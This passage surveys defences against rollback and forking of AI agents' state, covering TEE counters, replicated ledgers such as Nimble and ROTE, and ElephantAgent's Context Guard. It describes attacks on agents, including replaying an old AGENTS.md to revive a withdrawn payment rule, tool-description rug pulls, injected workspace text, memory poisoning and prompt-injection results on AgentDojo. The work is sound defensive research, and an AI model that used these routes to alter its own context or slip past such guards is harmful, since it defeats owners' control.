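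Some recent TEEs, including Intel TDX and AMD SEV, have no counter, according to Burke and colleagues. SEV here presumably includes SEV-SNP, its current version. On these platforms, they combine the TEE with a TPM, a hardware security module (a separate device that guards keys) or an outside counter service. The TPM in a cloud machine is often virtual, meaning that it is a program run by the cloud provider. If the provider can restore an old state of that program, the provider can turn back the counter.

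*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) adds counters to the trusted firmware of processors that use the open RISC-V design. The whole state-continuity mechanism adds less than 1.5% overhead. Each counter is tied to a program's permanent identifier rather than the hash of its code, so the program can still use its counter after an update. The work is aimed at cars and small connected devices, many of which have RPMB storage, and does not help an agent on a rented TDX machine.

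### Moving to another machine

Brandenburger and colleagues consider the main disadvantage of hardware counters to be that they are tied to one machine. Cloud providers move programs between servers for maintenance or load balancing, and an agent restored from a snapshot may well start on different hardware. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) includes AI agents among the programs that future networks will move from site to site, and lists counters among the state that has to move with a protected program.

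Copying the counter's value is not enough to move an agent safely between servers. Suppose the invoice agent moves from server A, whose counter is at 42, to server B, whose counter is at 17. Version 42 would fail B's check. Someone with the sealing key could reseal the state with B's number, but the old copy would still match A's counter, so the operator could run both copies. If the program first raises A's counter to disable the old copy and the transfer then fails, neither server has a usable state, much as when a single machine crashes partway through an update. Sealed state is also usually encrypted with a key that exists in only one processor, so B can't read it.

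Wilde and colleagues solve this with trusted firmware on both machines. The firmware on B loads the program but keeps it disabled. The copy on A encrypts its state with a key made for this one transfer and stops accepting input. The firmware then blocks the copy on A, enables the one on B, and destroys the one on A. If the transfer takes too long, the firmware on A lets its copy resume and the firmware on B destroys its own. With up to 16 kilobytes of state, the program was unavailable for 0.7 seconds. An agent with gigabytes of files and memory would presumably take much longer.

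Such a transfer needs server A to be running and trusted software on both servers to cooperate. If A has failed for good, its counter is lost, and nothing on B can show that the saved copy is the latest. A counter that several machines maintain jointly can survive the loss of one of them.

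## Replicated ledgers, and the detection of duplicate copies

When several machines hold the anchor together, an attacker who controls only one of them cannot roll it back. Such an anchor is often a ledger, an append-only, ordered record of committed state digests, and the machines that keep it are called replicas. A ledger can also help when two copies of an agent continue from the same checkpoint, a problem that a check at start-up does not solve.

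### One append and one read

*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) describes a ledger service for programs that run in TEEs. An ordinary, untrusted cloud database stores each program's ledger as a hash chain, where each entry contains the hash of the one before it. Small programs called endorsers, each in a TEE on its own machine, store only the newest entry of each ledger and the number of entries so far. Untrusted programs called coordinators relay the messages.

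Suppose five endorsers, A to E, protect the invoice agent, whose ledger has 41 entries. To commit version 42:

1. The agent signs the new state's digest together with the ledger's name and the number 42, and saves the state and the signature in its ordinary storage.
2. It asks for the digest and signature to become entry 42.
3. A coordinator writes the entry to the database and forwards it to the endorsers.
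4. Each endorser checks that 42 is one more than its own count. If so, it adds the entry to its chain, raises its count and signs the result.
5. Once three endorsers have signed, the coordinator returns their signatures as a receipt. Only then does the agent treat version 42 as committed.

After a restart, the agent sends a nonce and asks for the newest entry. Each endorser signs the nonce together with its newest entry and its count. The agent needs three signatures on the same answer. It then compares the digest in the entry with the state it has loaded. The nonce prevents the operator from replaying an old receipt.

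Suppose A, B and C signed entry 42 while a slow network kept it from D and E. A, B and C now have a count of 42, and their program has no command for lowering it, so the operator can collect at most two signatures for version 41, from D and E. That is too few, because a decision needs a quorum, which here is any three endorsers. Two quorums of q replicas out of n share at least 2q − n members, which here is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1. This overlap makes the ledger linearizable, meaning that a read which begins after an append has finished always returns that append or a later one.

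This procedure also handles a crash between two writes, which can lock out a program that relies on a simple counter. If the agent crashes after step 1, its storage is one version ahead of the ledger, so the restarted agent completes the append. If the original request was only delayed, the endorsers accept whichever request arrives first and reject the other, because 42 is no longer the next number. An operator can still collect several versions numbered 42 through repeated crashes, but once one is committed, only that version matches the digest in the ledger.

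### What a restarted replica remembers

The overlap argument fails if the shared replica reverts to an older count. If the replicas kept their counts in sealed files and reloaded them after a restart, an attacker could restart C with an old file, returning its count to 41. C, D and E would then form a quorum for version 41, even though the attacker rolled back only one machine.

An attacker can also use one rolled-back replica to create two histories. Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a blog on distributed computing, describes this attack on a group of three replicas, A, B and C. The attacker delays all messages between A and C and lets B approve one value with A, then rolls B back and lets it approve a different value with C. Each pair is a majority, and B ran the correct program throughout.

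One remedy is a larger overlap. Let f be the number of replicas that the attacker may have rolled back or taken over, and u the number that may fail to respond. A quorum can have at most n − u members, or the silent replicas could stop the service. Two quorums must share at least f + 1 replicas, so that at least one of them remembers correctly. Together these conditions give

2(n − u) − n ≥ f + 1, and therefore n ≥ f + 2u + 1.

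*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) uses a group of exactly this size. Five replicas can tolerate two silent machines and no compromised ones with quorums of three, or one silent and two compromised with quorums of four. As Decentralized Thoughts points out, a compromised replica can also refuse to answer. A service that has to keep running despite f such replicas must therefore be able to tolerate at least f silent machines, which requires at least 3f + 1 machines in total.

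Nimble avoids the larger group by keeping each endorser's count and signing key only in the TEE's memory. An endorser creates a new key whenever it starts, so if an attacker restarts C, its new key doesn't belong to the group. The attacker has removed an endorser but has not obtained one with an older count. This works only if the attacker cannot roll back the memory itself. If three of the five restart, no quorum is left, and Angel and colleagues acknowledge that the service must then give up either its guarantee or its availability.

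A provider therefore has to replace lost endorsers before too many are gone. To change the group, a coordinator asks the old endorsers to sign their final state and erase their keys, then loads that state into the new endorsers. The new endorsers start work only after checking that a quorum of the old group has stopped and that their own state contains the latest entry any member of that quorum reported for each ledger. Every committed entry reached a majority of the old group, so any quorum includes at least one endorser that has it, and no committed entry is lost. In tests with three endorsers, the service processed no requests during the change, which took 0.8 seconds for 100,000 ledgers and 7.1 seconds for a million.

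### ROTE and Narrator

ROTE, a system by Matetic and colleagues, spreads counters over machines that already run SGX, with each machine storing counter values for the others. When a program updates its state, a service on its machine raises the counter and sends the signed value to the rest of the group. The other machines record the value and send it back. The first machine returns these replies for checking, waits for a final confirmation, and only then seals the new state. After a restart, the service asks the group for its values and compares the highest with the number in its sealed state. Matetic and colleagues conclude from their analysis that an attacker within the assumed limits can defeat this only by resetting the entire group to its initial state.

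Niu, Peng and colleagues (2022) found a flaw in ROTE's restart procedure that allows both rollbacks and forks. Their system, *Narrator*, uses a corrected version and stores a digest of each program's state instead of a counter. Each program can order its own updates, so the replicas don't need to agree on a single order for all programs' updates, which saves messages. Like Memoir, Narrator can recover reliably from crashes only if the protected program is deterministic.

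Someone also has to decide which machines belong to the group. In ROTE, an administrator decides. Narrator sets up the group once using a blockchain, a ledger maintained by parties who need not trust one another. This replaces trust in the administrator with the assumption that fewer than a third of the blockchain's committee is malicious. Recording every update on the blockchain would be far too slow, since a Bitcoin transaction can take up to an hour to become final.

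The table compares published measurements for the three systems. The code sizes come from Angel and colleagues.

| System | What each replica keeps | Time per update | Lines of trusted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | a counter value for each machine in the group | 1–2 ms on a local network | 1,100 |
| Narrator | a digest of each program's latest state | 3–8 ms with five machines on a local network | 5,100 |
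| Nimble | the newest entry and the length of each ledger | under 3.2 ms for 90% of requests with a database in memory; typically 30–40 ms with Microsoft's cloud storage | 2,300 |

The set-ups differ too much to rank the three systems, but all are fast enough for agents. Even Nimble's slower set-up handled about 2,600 updates per second, far more than the 100 needed by the thousand agents in the earlier example. Its occasional delays of up to two seconds would be noticeable, but comparable to a model call. The small amount of trusted code matters because customers have to be able to check it. Having little code also helped Angel and colleagues prove, using a program that checks proofs, that Nimble's core protocol is safe.

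### Copying the disk as well as the digest

A ledger of digests lets an agent detect that its newest state is missing, but not recover that state. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *ROLLBACCINE*, distinguish rollback detection, which turns an attack into an outage, from rollback resistance, where the program recovers to a state it could also have reached after an ordinary crash. Resistance requires another machine to have a copy of the data.

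Rollbaccine keeps such a copy without any change to the application. It runs inside the protected virtual machine as a Linux component between the file system and the disk, where it intercepts every write and sends it to a backup. Waiting for the backup each time would be slow, so Rollbaccine waits only on writes flagged as urgent and copies the others in the background. The operating system already sets this flag when a program asks it to force data to disk to ensure that the data will survive a crash.

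This reduced speed by at most 19% in tests with the PostgreSQL database, the file system of the Hadoop data-processing software and a simulated web server. A simulated mail server, which forces data to disk very often, had a much higher overhead of 71% in throughput and a factor of 2.7 in latency. Chu and colleagues also report 208 times Nimble's performance on workloads with many writes.

Since Rollbaccine covers the whole disk, it would protect AGENTS.md in the reviewer attack even if nobody had listed that file as important. Its protection has two gaps that matter for agents. First, if the agent doesn't force a checkpoint to disk, an attacker can cut the power before the checkpoint is safe, and Rollbaccine treats the loss as normal. Chu and colleagues give the example of a counter of failed password attempts that the program fails to force to disk. Frameworks that save checkpoints in the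 background may leave the newest ones exposed in the same way. Second, if an intruder inside the virtual machine copies version 1 of AGENTS.md over version 2, Rollbaccine backs up the old policy like any other write. Self-state attacks also use this gap.

### When the replicas themselves elect a leader

Many replicated databases let their replicas elect a leader, which puts all updates in order. They divide time into numbered epochs, and each replica may vote for only one leader per epoch. If a replica votes, crashes and restarts from an older file, it has no record of its vote and can vote again in the same epoch. Two leaders might then record different entries under the same epoch number.

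*CHIMERA* (Liu, Wen et al., 2026) compares four ways of recovering such a replica safely. The replica can increment a trusted counter at every update, which is slow. It can rebuild its state from the other replicas' memory, but this doesn't recover its own past votes, so it can't participate for several epochs. The group can grow to 3f + 1 members, which reduced performance by about 10% for small groups and 20% when f was 20. Or the replica can rejoin as a new member, as in Nimble, and copy all its data again, which may take hours or days for a very large database.

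Chimera combines the first two methods. A replica protects its epoch and its vote with a counter, because no other machine can reconstruct them and they seldom change. It recovers the log of updates, which changes constantly, from the other replicas. The counter rises by exactly one with each epoch, so its value is also the epoch number. Suppose a restarted replica finds a sealed vote from epoch 6 while the counter stands at 7. It can't distinguish a write interrupted by a crash from an old file that someone restored, so in either case it moves to epoch 7 and casts no vote there.

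A restarted leader first moves the group to a new epoch, so that leftover entries from the old epoch can't conflict with new entries. It then collects replies from f + 1 of the 2f + 1 replicas and adopts the most recent log among them, which contains every committed entry by the overlap argument. The counter part of this design works because skipping a vote does no lasting harm, but an agent that has lost its newest permissions has no equally harmless value to substitute for them.

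Chimera does not cover an attacker who runs two copies of the same replica. *Pallas and Aegis* (Decouchant, Kozhaya and colleagues, 2026) handles this case by having every trusted component create a new random identifier when it starts and ask the group for permission to join. The group approves at most one instance of each replica per session, which is a fixed series of voting rounds. The approved instance starts voting only in the next session, so two copies never vote in the same session.

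### Two agents from one checkpoint

Duplicate agents raise a similar difficulty, because a freshness check doesn't show that a copy is the only one. Suppose the operator starts two copies of the invoice agent, P and Q, from version 42, the latest checkpoint. Both request the ledger's newest entry, get a valid receipt for 42, and load a state that matches it. The check is correct for both, since each has the latest committed state.

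Endorsers accept only the next entry number in sequence, so the duplicate copies P and Q conflict when they first try to commit. If P appends its new state as entry 43, the endorsers raise their counts to 43. They then reject Q's attempt to append a different state as entry 43 because they expect entry 44. If both requests arrive at the same moment, two quorums still cannot sign different versions of entry 43, because the quorums overlap.

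Q's response to the rejection matters just as much. If Q treats it as a temporary conflict, it might resubmit its own state as entry 44. That entry would have the correct number and a valid signature, since both copies have the same signing key. The ledger would then contain a single chain in which Q's state silently replaces P's. In Nimble's procedure, a program whose append fails reads the newest entry and continues from the state recorded there, so Q would have to discard its own changes and adopt P's state.

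The rejection also comes too late for anything Q did before its first commit. If Q pays an invoice and then tries to record the payment, the ledger can refuse the record but can't recover the money. To avoid this, the agent has to commit its intention to pay, and wait for the receipt, before it pays. A copy that never commits anything is never rejected, and can keep acting on version 42 after P has recorded in version 43 that a permission was withdrawn. A new read with a fresh nonce would reveal this, but only if the copy performs one. Fernandez and Brito (2023) try to prevent duplicates from running at all, using leases backed by TEEs. A lease is a permission to run that expires unless renewed, so its protection generally depends on reliable clocks.

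Some forks are deliberate, as when a developer starts several agents from one E2B snapshot to try different approaches. Each agent could have its own ledger after the split, since a shared one would reject all but the first agent.

### Clients that remember for the server

Brandenburger and colleagues designed the Lightweight Collective Memory protocol to detect forks without a trusted counter or a group of replicas. A service's clients remember a little of its history and send it back with each request.

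The service runs in a TEE and numbers every operation. After operation oₜ from client i, it computes

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ oₜ ‖ t ‖ i),

so that hₜ summarises the whole history up to that point. The client stores t and hₜ from the reply and includes them in its next request. The service keeps a table with the last pair it gave each client, and stops if the two don't match. Each client stores only a small, constant amount of data. In tests, a database with this protection reached 72% to 98% of the throughput of the same database running under SGX alone.

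Suppose the invoice agent's clients are an owner and two accountants, and the owner withdraws the payment rule in operation 42. If the operator then restores the state saved after operation 41, the restored table will have an earlier number for the owner. The owner's next request will contain the number 42, so the service will detect the rollback as soon as it receives that request.

But the operator can leave the original running for the owner and send only the accountants' requests to the restored copy. The accountants' last operations were before 42, so their stored values match, and the restored copy keeps paying invoices under the old rule. From then on the operator has to keep the two groups apart, because if a later request from an accountant reaches the owner's copy, or one from the owner reaches the accountants' copy, the hashes differ and the service stops. This property, called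 fork-linearizability, is the strongest the clients can get when a rollback is possible, they never talk to each other directly, and there is no trusted permanent memory.

Each reply also contains the number of the latest operation that a majority of clients is known to have seen. The owner would notice that this number never reaches 42, which is grounds for suspicion but not proof, because the accountants might be inactive. Clients can make the signal more reliable by sending empty operations at regular intervals. The accountants get no such warning, because they are two of the three clients and the number keeps rising on their copy.

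An operator can thus hide a fork from the clients in the larger group for as long as it keeps the groups apart. If the owner and an accountant compare their latest numbers and hashes by telephone, they can discover the fork at once. The protocol also assumes that all clients are honest, keep their stored values, and send requests. An agent that runs overnight on a timer gets no client messages, so a rollback in the evening could go undetected until someone contacts it in the morning.

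### What the hardware has to guarantee

In all these systems, a signature or reply is trustworthy only if the TEE that produced it works as intended. Angel et al. and Chu et al. exclude physical attacks from their analyses. According to Angel et al., the current versions of SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP can't withstand an attacker with physical access, because their makers traded some memory protection for speed. The original SGX did detect replayed memory, but it limited protected memory to 128 megabytes.

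Three physical attacks each break a different assumption. BadRAM, published in 2024, breaks the assumption that no two memory addresses refer to the same place. The attacker alters the chip that stores a memory module's reported size, so that a second address leads to the same memory cells. The host can then use that address to copy encrypted memory and write it back later. On SEV-SNP, the host can also falsify the attestation.

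AMD responded with a check at boot. Such checks assume that the memory will keep behaving as it did at start-up. Battering RAM (2025) breaks that assumption with a small circuit board placed between the processor and the memory, which acts normally during boot and redirects addresses afterwards. The attack works against both SGX and SEV-SNP.

TEE.fail, also from 2025, breaks the assumption that keys inside a TEE remain secret. The attacker records the encrypted traffic between processor and memory. Because the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, patterns in the traffic can reveal a signing key. With Intel's attestation keys, the attacker can forge statements that a program is running under SGX or TDX.

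Replayed memory would undermine Nimble's main defence, since an endorser could return to a count of 41 without restarting, and so keep its key. With quorums of three out of five, one such endorser may be enough to break the freshness guarantee, because the operator can withhold entry 42 from two others. Quorums of four would tolerate two compromised endorsers, but the service would stop whenever two endorsers were unavailable. With quorums of four, a flaw in one type of hardware would not break the guarantee if no more than two of the five endorsers used that type.

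Larger quorums don't help against a stolen attestation key. A Nimble client can learn the current group's public keys from the service and rely on attestation to confirm that the keys belong to genuine endorsers. A provider with a stolen attestation key could forge attestations, present five ordinary programs as the new group, and have them sign whatever it likes. All three attacks require access to the server's hardware, so they matter most when the suspected attacker is the cloud provider or its staff, and much less when it is an intruder with only a stolen password.

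## Checking an agent's context against a ledger before every query

A ledger protects only the data whose digest it contains, so an agent's designer has to decide what to hash. ElephantAgent, the system by Jin and colleagues that blocked the replayed AGENTS.md, hashes the agent's tool descriptions, instructions and stored history. Before every query, a component called the Context Guard compares the result with the ledger. The Context Guard runs beside the agent inside a TEE, and the ledger is a Nimble service running in TEEs on other machines.

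### What goes into the digest

Jin and colleagues call the protected data the contextual state, written Cₜ = (Tₜ, Mₜ) after query t. The tool state Tₜ contains each tool's name, description, input and output formats, and permissions. The memory Mₜ contains long-term instructions such as AGENTS.md; the transcript of queries, replies and tool results; and managed files such as the agent's notes, which someone must enrol for protection. The digest of the contextual state is hₜ = H(Cₜ).

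Before hashing, the guard encodes the state so that two different states never produce the same bytes. Simply joining the texts would not guarantee this, because someone could move a sentence from the start of the transcript to the end of the instructions and the joined text could stay the same. That move matters because a model may give an instruction far more weight than a quoted web page.

A component belongs in the contextual state if the agent uses it as stable input for its decisions, the same content always produces the same encoding, and protecting it is worth the overhead.

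Build outputs and log files in the agent's working directory fail the first criterion because builds and running services rewrite them between queries. The guard would treat every rewrite as tampering and stop the agent. Jin and colleagues therefore leave workspace files out and give them no authority. The model sees their content only when a tool reads them, and that content then enters the transcript as a tool result.

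This lets the host insert text into the agent's transcript, which the researchers tested. Their agent read a security advisory cached in its working directory, and the host added a notice to that file between two queries. In all ten trials, the continuity checks passed and the notice entered the transcript. The host could also replace a workspace file with a genuine older version. If the invoice agent looks up bank details in a supplier list that only the owner edits, the owner should enrol that list. The owner should also enrol any file of cached credentials.

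### From the first approval to the next commit

The first run has no earlier state to compare with, so somebody has to approve the initial state. In the implementation the user does this by hand, though a company could have the guard verify vendors' signatures instead. A poisoned tool description that gets past this approval becomes part of the reference.

The guard then picks a random 128-bit label ℓ for a new ledger, commits (ℓ, 0, h₀) and verifies the signed receipt. It also stores a sealed snapshot of the state and starts a local ledger, a sealed file that holds the receipts. Nobody can add an entry without the label, so the guard reveals it only over an encrypted connection to the attested ledger service.

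Suppose the invoice agent has completed 42 queries and a new one arrives.

1. The guard hashes the current tools and memory, giving h, and reads its latest entry number from the local ledger.
2. It sends the ledger service a nonce n.
3. The service returns the last entry (id, h′) with a signature over ℓ, id, h′ and n.
4. The guard checks the signature and the nonce. It continues only if id is 42 and h′ = h.

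If anything differs, the guard refuses the query before it reaches the model. Otherwise, the guard keeps the verified content in TEE memory, so the host can't swap the file after the check and give the model different text.

The agent now plans and calls its tools. When it has finished, the guard updates the state.

1. It works out state 43 from the query, the plan and the tool results, without changing any files yet, and computes h₄₃.
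2. It seals a pending record containing ℓ, the number 43, h₄₃ and the list of actions, and writes it to disk.
3. It commits (43, h₄₃) to the ledger, which accepts the entry only if the last one is 42.
4. It verifies the receipt and writes state 43 to the local files.
5. It adds the entry and its receipt to the local ledger, then deletes the pending record.

The pending record lets the guard recover from a crash at any of these points. After a restart, the guard compares the record with the last entry in the remote ledger.

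| Time of the crash | Last remote entry | What the guard does after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Before it seals the record | 42 | continues from state 42, and the user has to repeat the query |
| After sealing, before the ledger accepts the entry | 42 | discards the record and continues from state 42 |
| After the ledger accepts, before the receipt arrives | 43 | finds that the entry matches the record, keeps the signed answer as its receipt, and writes state 43 |
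| During the local write | 43 | completes the half-written files from the record |
| After the local write, before the local ledger entry | 43 | adds the missing entry |
| After the local ledger entry | 43 | deletes the record |

A simple counter can cause a lockout after a crash. ElephantAgent avoids this because the information needed to rebuild the new state is on disk before the ledger is updated. The record contains the plan and the tool results, so the guard doesn't have to run the model again, and ElephantAgent doesn't need the deterministic execution that Memoir requires. But the tools run before the guard seals the record, so a crash before the commit can leave the agent with no memory of, for example, a payment it made.

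A delayed message may cause a problem that the table doesn't cover. If the agent crashes while the commit request is still in the network, the restarted guard may read entry 42 and discard the record before the request arrives. The ledger then contains a digest for state 43 that matches no saved state, and the agent stops. Nimble's procedure would avoid this because the restarted program completes the append instead of abandoning it. The published algorithms for ElephantAgent don't seem to handle this case. The failure would make the agent unavailable but would not let it accept an old state.

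### Admitting an edit by the owner

Suppose the owner opens AGENTS.md in an editor and deletes the rule that lets a supplier's invoices through without approval. The guard can't distinguish this edit from tampering, so the owner has to approve an update u = (κ, x, x′), which names the changed component κ and its exact old and new contents, x and x′. The guard checks that the file now contains x′ and keeps the approval in TEE memory.

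At the next query, the guard makes a copy of the state in memory, replaces x′ with x in the copy, and hashes it. If the digest matches the last ledger entry, which still refers to the old file, the agent works with x′, and the commit at the end of the query covers the new content. An approval is valid for only one change. If an attacker replays it after a later edit, x no longer matches the latest state and the check fails.

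The ledger doesn't record the new file until that next query commits, so the withdrawal appears to be unprotected until then. If the host crashes the agent, which erases the approval in memory, and restores the old file, the state matches the last ledger entry and the agent follows the payment rule again. The proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only changes that a completed query has recorded in the ledger. An owner who withdraws a permission would do well to send a short query immediately and wait for the answer.

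### The guarantee and its proof

Jin and colleagues define contextual state continuity by comparing the real agent with an ideal one on a machine that nobody can tamper with. Both start from the same approved state C₀ and receive the same queries Q = (q₁, q₂, …). They also get the same Ω, which stands for everything the queries don't determine, such as the model's replies and the tools' results. The ideal agent passes through the states C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on, which gives the reference ledger

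L* = ((0, h₀), (1, h₁), (2, h₂), …).

The real system has the property if it produces the same sequence of numbers and digests for every C₀, Q and Ω. A refused query adds nothing to the sequence. So whenever the guard accepts a state Ĉ under the number t̂, and the agent has completed t queries, it must be true that

(t̂, H(Ĉ)) = (t, hₜ).

The proof needs five assumptions:

- The ledger is linearizable and append-only, it accepts entries only in sequence, and only attested copies of the service hold its signing key.
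- Nobody can forge the service's signatures.
- Nobody can find two states with the same digest.
- The guard runs correctly inside its TEE, and nothing can bypass it.
- The guard has an authenticated connection to the genuine service, which accepts entries for this ledger from this guard alone.

The argument is by induction on the number of completed queries. At the start, both agents have the approved state C₀, and the ledger contains (0, h₀). Suppose they have the same state Cₜ after t queries, so the last ledger entry is (t, hₜ). The nonce shows that the service responded after the guard sent its request, and linearizability means the response contains the last entry. If the guard accepts Ĉ, then H(Ĉ) = hₜ, and since nobody can find a second state with that digest, Ĉ must be Cₜ. Both agents then apply the same query and the same Ω to the same state, so both reach Cₜ₊₁. After a crash, the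 pending record ensures that the update takes effect either completely or not at all.

The guarantee does not protect against malicious instructions in tool results. Ω is the same for both agents, so such an instruction reaches the ideal agent too, and whatever it does to the memory counts as faithful. The definition also does not limit the attempts that precede a completed query. If the system repeats interrupted queries automatically, the host can still use crashes to force another attempt, as in Burke and colleagues' system, and it may be able to tell from the tool calls before the commit which replies to discard.

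The guarantee also depends heavily on the first assumption. Jin and colleagues rely on Nimble for the ledger's correctness and do not prove it again. They loaded the guard's and the ledger's secret keys locally in their experiments, but for real use they recommend a key service that releases the keys only to attested software. A host that obtained the guard's key could open and forge the sealed files.

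### Getting every path to the model through the check

The fourth assumption, that nothing bypasses the guard, depends on the agent program around the guard. Jin and colleagues used about 12,000 lines of code to build the guard into DeepSeek Harness, about five times the size of Nimble's trusted code. They read the harness's source to find every path by which content reaches the model or the saved session, and changed five of those paths.

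Because the harness rereads AGENTS.md during a session, a guard that checked the file separately could approve one version while the harness sent another. The researchers replaced the harness's loader with one that reads each instruction file once per step, checks it against the approved state and puts those same bytes into the request.

After a plugin has inspected a model request or a tool call, the harness may wait for other work before sending it, and a tool's definition or program can change during that wait. Jin and colleagues added a final check just before sending, with no wait between the two. This was their only change to the harness's runtime code, and it affected two files. In four controlled tests where they made a change during the wait, the harness sent the changed version all four times without the final check and never with it.

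Two more paths involve the saved session. The harness writes events to disk in the background, regardless of where a query begins or ends, so the guard keeps them out of the accepted session until the query commits. When the harness resumes a session, it also adds its own repair entries before any plugin starts. The guard must therefore authenticate the stored session inside the component that loads it, before the harness alters it. Finally, when an MCP server reconnects, it registers its tools again, and the guard compares their descriptions with the approved ones at the next check.

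The four tests show that the waiting gap was real, but they are poor evidence that no other gap exists. The researchers found these paths by reading the code, and a new version of the harness may add more paths. Anyone who wants ElephantAgent's guarantee for a different agent program would have to repeat the search.

### Attacks on the mechanism, and what it costs

The guard stopped the rollback and the rug pull in all ten trials of each, before the agent sent a model request, contacted a review service or changed the ledger.

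Jin and colleagues then attacked the mechanism itself in 14 ways, ten times each. They edited memory files, redirected the guard's connection to a proxy or a false ledger service, and crashed the guard just after a commit. They also altered the local ledger and snapshots or replaced them with older ones, and restored the discarded state after a recovery. All 140 attempts failed, and every interrupted update completed at the next start.

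The result of a digest comparison doesn't vary by chance, so repeated success is less informative than the choice of attacks. The researchers chose attacks that the proof already covers, so the trials mostly test the code. They didn't try to break the TEE, for instance with the physical attacks on memory that defeat SGX and SEV-SNP.

To measure the guard's overhead, the researchers had the agent carry out five programming tasks, ten times each with and without the guard. Each task had two phases, and the second resumed the saved session. The agent completed all the tasks both ways. The time spent waiting for the model varies from call to call, so the researchers set it to the same value in both versions to calculate the adjusted overhead in the table. The last two columns give the size of the contextual state and the total size of the snapshots.

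| Task | Without the guard | With the guard | Adjusted overhead | State | Snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a word counter | 8.5 s | 9.2 s | 1.07× | 61 KB | 161 KB |
| Add a median function | 10.1 s | 10.5 s | 1.06× | 74 KB | 195 KB |
| Add a temperature conversion | 9.7 s | 10.5 s | 1.06× | 71 KB | 175 KB |
| Repair a pricing library | 17.1 s | 17.7 s | 1.05× | 191 KB | 506 KB |
| Extend a query engine | 54.0 s | 55.9 s | 1.02× | 479 KB | 1,275 KB |

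The guard added 0.6 to 1.0 seconds to each trial. Communicating with the ledger took about 60 milliseconds of this, and most of the rest was spent encoding, hashing and writing sealed files on the agent's machine. Attesting the ledger service takes another 1.6 seconds, but the guard does this only at first deployment and after a recovery.

All the machines were in one data centre, which helped keep delays low. The ledger's five nodes ran on two machines, three on one and two on the other. If the machine with three nodes fails, the remaining two can't form a quorum and the agent stops. A real deployment would need separate machines, preferably in different places, and each round trip would take longer.

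The local work grows with the context because the guard hashes the entire state every time. In a separate test with a simulated model, the guard added 23 milliseconds per step for a state of 733 KB and 74 milliseconds for one of 2.9 MB. Hashing only the new part of the transcript, as a hash chain does, would largely avoid this growth.

Storage could become the bigger problem, since the implementation saves a full snapshot at every commit. If an agent added 10 KB to its state with each query, after a thousand queries the state would be 10 MB, but the snapshots would total about 5 GB. The protocol also permits less frequent snapshots, but the owner would then have fewer states to return to.

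### Refusals, deletions and long queries

A guard that refuses to continue on any mismatch gives an attacker an easy way to stop the agent. The host can change one byte of a protected file or block the connection to the ledger, though it could switch off the machine anyway. This matters more with outsiders. A tool provider that rewords a description, even in an ordinary software update, stops every agent that approved the old wording. The owner then has to approve the change, and owners who receive many such requests may stop reading them.

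Deleting the sealed files can let an attacker roll back the agent's context. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a deletion stops the session, and that a restarted session must get approval for the local content it starts from. The remote ledger still has the latest digest, but its label was in the deleted files, so the new session can't retrieve it. The attacker can then put version 1 of AGENTS.md in place and wait for someone to approve it as the initial state. The rollback succeeds unless that person remembers what the file should contain. An owner could guard against this by keeping a copy of the latest receipt somewhere else.

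ElephantAgent also requires the whole agent program to run in a TEE, which many personal computers can't provide. Even without a TEE, the remote ledger would expose a rollback by an intruder who can only write files and can't reach the keys, because that intruder can't alter a running guard. The TEE is essential against the host's operator, but it doesn't separate programs inside the same virtual machine. A coding agent runs commands and tests that a model has just written, and if those run in the guard's virtual machine with enough privileges, a prompt injection could use them to attack the guard.

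The guard checks the ledger once per query, and a query may run for hours. During that time the host can't alter the verified content in TEE memory, and the guard keeps comparing instruction files and tool definitions with the approved versions. But these comparisons are local, so they don't reveal whether another copy of the agent has committed in the meantime. A crash late in the query loses all the work since the last commit, but the work's effects on other systems remain.

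Committing after every step would shorten both periods. The measured overhead per step is well under a tenth of a second for states up to about 3 MB, much less than a model call takes. It would be harder to decide what a half-finished query leaves in the state, because the present design treats a query as one update.

### MemLineage and LogAct

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) logs individual memory entries rather than digests of whole states. Each entry has a digital signature from the user, agent or tool that wrote it. The log is a Merkle tree, in which each hash combines the two below it, up to a single root that depends on every entry. A short list of hashes, called an inclusion proof, shows that a given entry is in the tree. When the agent retrieves a memory, MemLineage checks the signature and the inclusion proof before the text reaches the model.

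MemLineage is mainly meant to track where memories come from. Each entry lists the earlier entries that influenced it and how heavily each is weighted. If a strong chain of influence leads back to an untrusted web page, the agent may still use the entry to answer questions but not to justify a sensitive action such as a payment. This addresses in-band attacks, which ElephantAgent lets through. In a scripted test with three kinds of memory poisoning, signatures and the log alone stopped one kind, while the full system stopped all three.

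The design offers little protection against a rollback. MemLineage keeps the root on the machine that runs the agent, and Ouyang and Hou exclude attackers who control that machine. Anyone who can restore the entries, the log and the root together gets a consistent older memory. Moving the root to a remote ledger would fix this, but an inclusion proof shows only that an entry was once written. MemLineage deletes an entry by adding a marker to the log, so the original stays there and its inclusion proof remains valid. A program that checks inclusion but doesn't look for a later marker would still accept a deleted entry, such as a withdrawn approval.

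The checks are fast. Storing an entry takes 0.21 milliseconds and verifying one takes 0.08. Ouyang and Hou expect the time to produce an inclusion proof to grow with the logarithm of the log's size, but in their measurements it grew roughly in proportion to the size, from 16 microseconds for 16 entries to 299 for 256. If that continues, a proof in a log of 100,000 entries would take about a tenth of a second.

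LogAct, a design from Meta, records actions before they happen. As Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, describe it, the agent is split among four kinds of program that communicate through a shared log:

1. The driver queries the model and appends the action it proposes, called an intention.
2. Voters, which may be fixed rules or other models, examine the intention and append their votes.
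3. A decider counts the votes and appends a commit or an abort.
4. The executor carries out committed intentions and appends the results.

Each program may write only its own types of entry. If the model's code takes over the executor, it still can't cast votes or approve its own actions, as long as the executor runs on separate infrastructure. A coding agent would need this separation if its commands ran beside ElephantAgent's guard. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, two voters reduced successful attacks on an older model from 48.2% to 1.4%. This result probably overstates the method's effectiveness, because the rules for one voter came from that model's runs on the same benchmark.

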